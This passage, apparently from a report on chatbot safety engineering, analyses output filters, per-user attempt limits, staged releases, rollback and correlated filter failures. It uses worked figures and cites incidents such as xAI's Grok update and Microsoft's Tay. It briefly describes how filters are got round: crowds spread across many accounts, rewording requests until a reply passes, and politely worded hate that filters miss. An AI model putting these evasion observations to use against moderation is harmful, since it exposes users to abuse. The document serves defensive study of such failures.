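Checking replies before publication has the best experimental support. When Welbl and colleagues added an output filter to their most strictly filtered model, it removed nearly all of the remaining measured toxicity. They measured toxicity with Perspective and used a separate classifier as the filter. But they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, which was labelled by Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, so the two may share some weaknesses.

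Limiting each user's attempts works against one persistent user but not against a crowd. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing abuse, a user who gets 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. If 1,500 people make 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. An operator could also count blocked attempts across all accounts and pause the feature when they surge.

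In a staged release, a new version serves a small share of users first. The amount of abuse published then depends on four numbers:

abusive replies = replies per hour × share of traffic × abuse rate × hours until rollback

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day, and an update with a bad instruction makes one in 100 abusive. If the update reaches all users for 16 hours, the length of time xAI's faulty update was live, the chatbot publishes about 6,700 abusive replies. If the update reaches 5% of users and the operator withdraws it after two hours, the chatbot publishes about 42.

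The operator has to notice the problem within those two hours, and even a mediocre filter can help. If the filter catches 60% of abuse and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless replies, then in two hours at 5% of traffic it would normally flag about 55 replies, and about 79 with the bad instruction. Chance alone would rarely cause such a rise, so the operator can tell from the total that something is wrong, even though most of the flags are mistakes. Polite racism that the filter can't detect wouldn't change the total, so people also need to read a random sample of replies and follow up users' reports.

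A small first stage will usually miss rare failures. If only one reply in 10,000 is abusive, the same two hours will probably produce none. The first users may also be too friendly, as Microsoft's testers apparently were with Tay, so the operator should include people who will try to provoke the chatbot.

Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It has to cover everything that affects a reply, including the model, the system prompt, the filter's settings and the code that assembles the model's input. The defect in xAI's Grok in July 2025 was in that code, so restoring the published system prompt alone would not have removed the old instructions. Rollback also cannot remove copies that others have made of the output, such as Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

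### Why layers can fail together

Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is toxic and a filter catches 95% of toxic text. The remaining 5% should reach users:

1/10,000 × 0.05 = 1/200,000

The calculation is valid only if the filter catches 95% of *this chatbot's* toxic replies. Developers usually measure that rate on a test set, but the abuse that remains after preference training is probably more polite than the abuse in the test set, and so harder to catch.

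Suppose the filter catches 99% of openly abusive text but only 19% of politely worded hate, and the chatbot writes ten million replies, 1,000 of them toxic.

| | Openly abusive, caught | Politely worded, caught | All toxic text, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,881 of 1,900 | 19 of 100 | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) |
| Chatbot's replies | 198 of 200 | 152 of 800 | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

The filter catches the same share of each kind of abuse as it did in the test, but 650 toxic replies reach users instead of 50. That is about one in 15,000, or 13 times the expected rate. The catch rates in this example are invented but not extreme. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tested moderation models on hostility presented as reasoned argument. One general language model, GPT-OSS-20B, detected 78.7% of ordinary hateful posts but only 10.7% of the hardest set.

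A second filter with the same strengths and weaknesses would add little. Even if the two filters made their mistakes independently within each kind of abuse, about 525 toxic replies in ten million would get through, nearly all of them polite. Multiplying the two 5% miss rates gives a misleading estimate of only two or three. Hostile users make this worse by rewording their requests until a reply passes.

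To find its filter's real catch rate, an operator needs toxic replies from its own chatbot, collected through red-teaming, users' reports and random checks. Replies that the filter flagged aren't enough, because they include none of its misses. An additional layer is most useful if it relies on information the existing filter doesn't use. For example, a filter that reads the user's question together with the reply might have caught Google's polite but racist safety advice.
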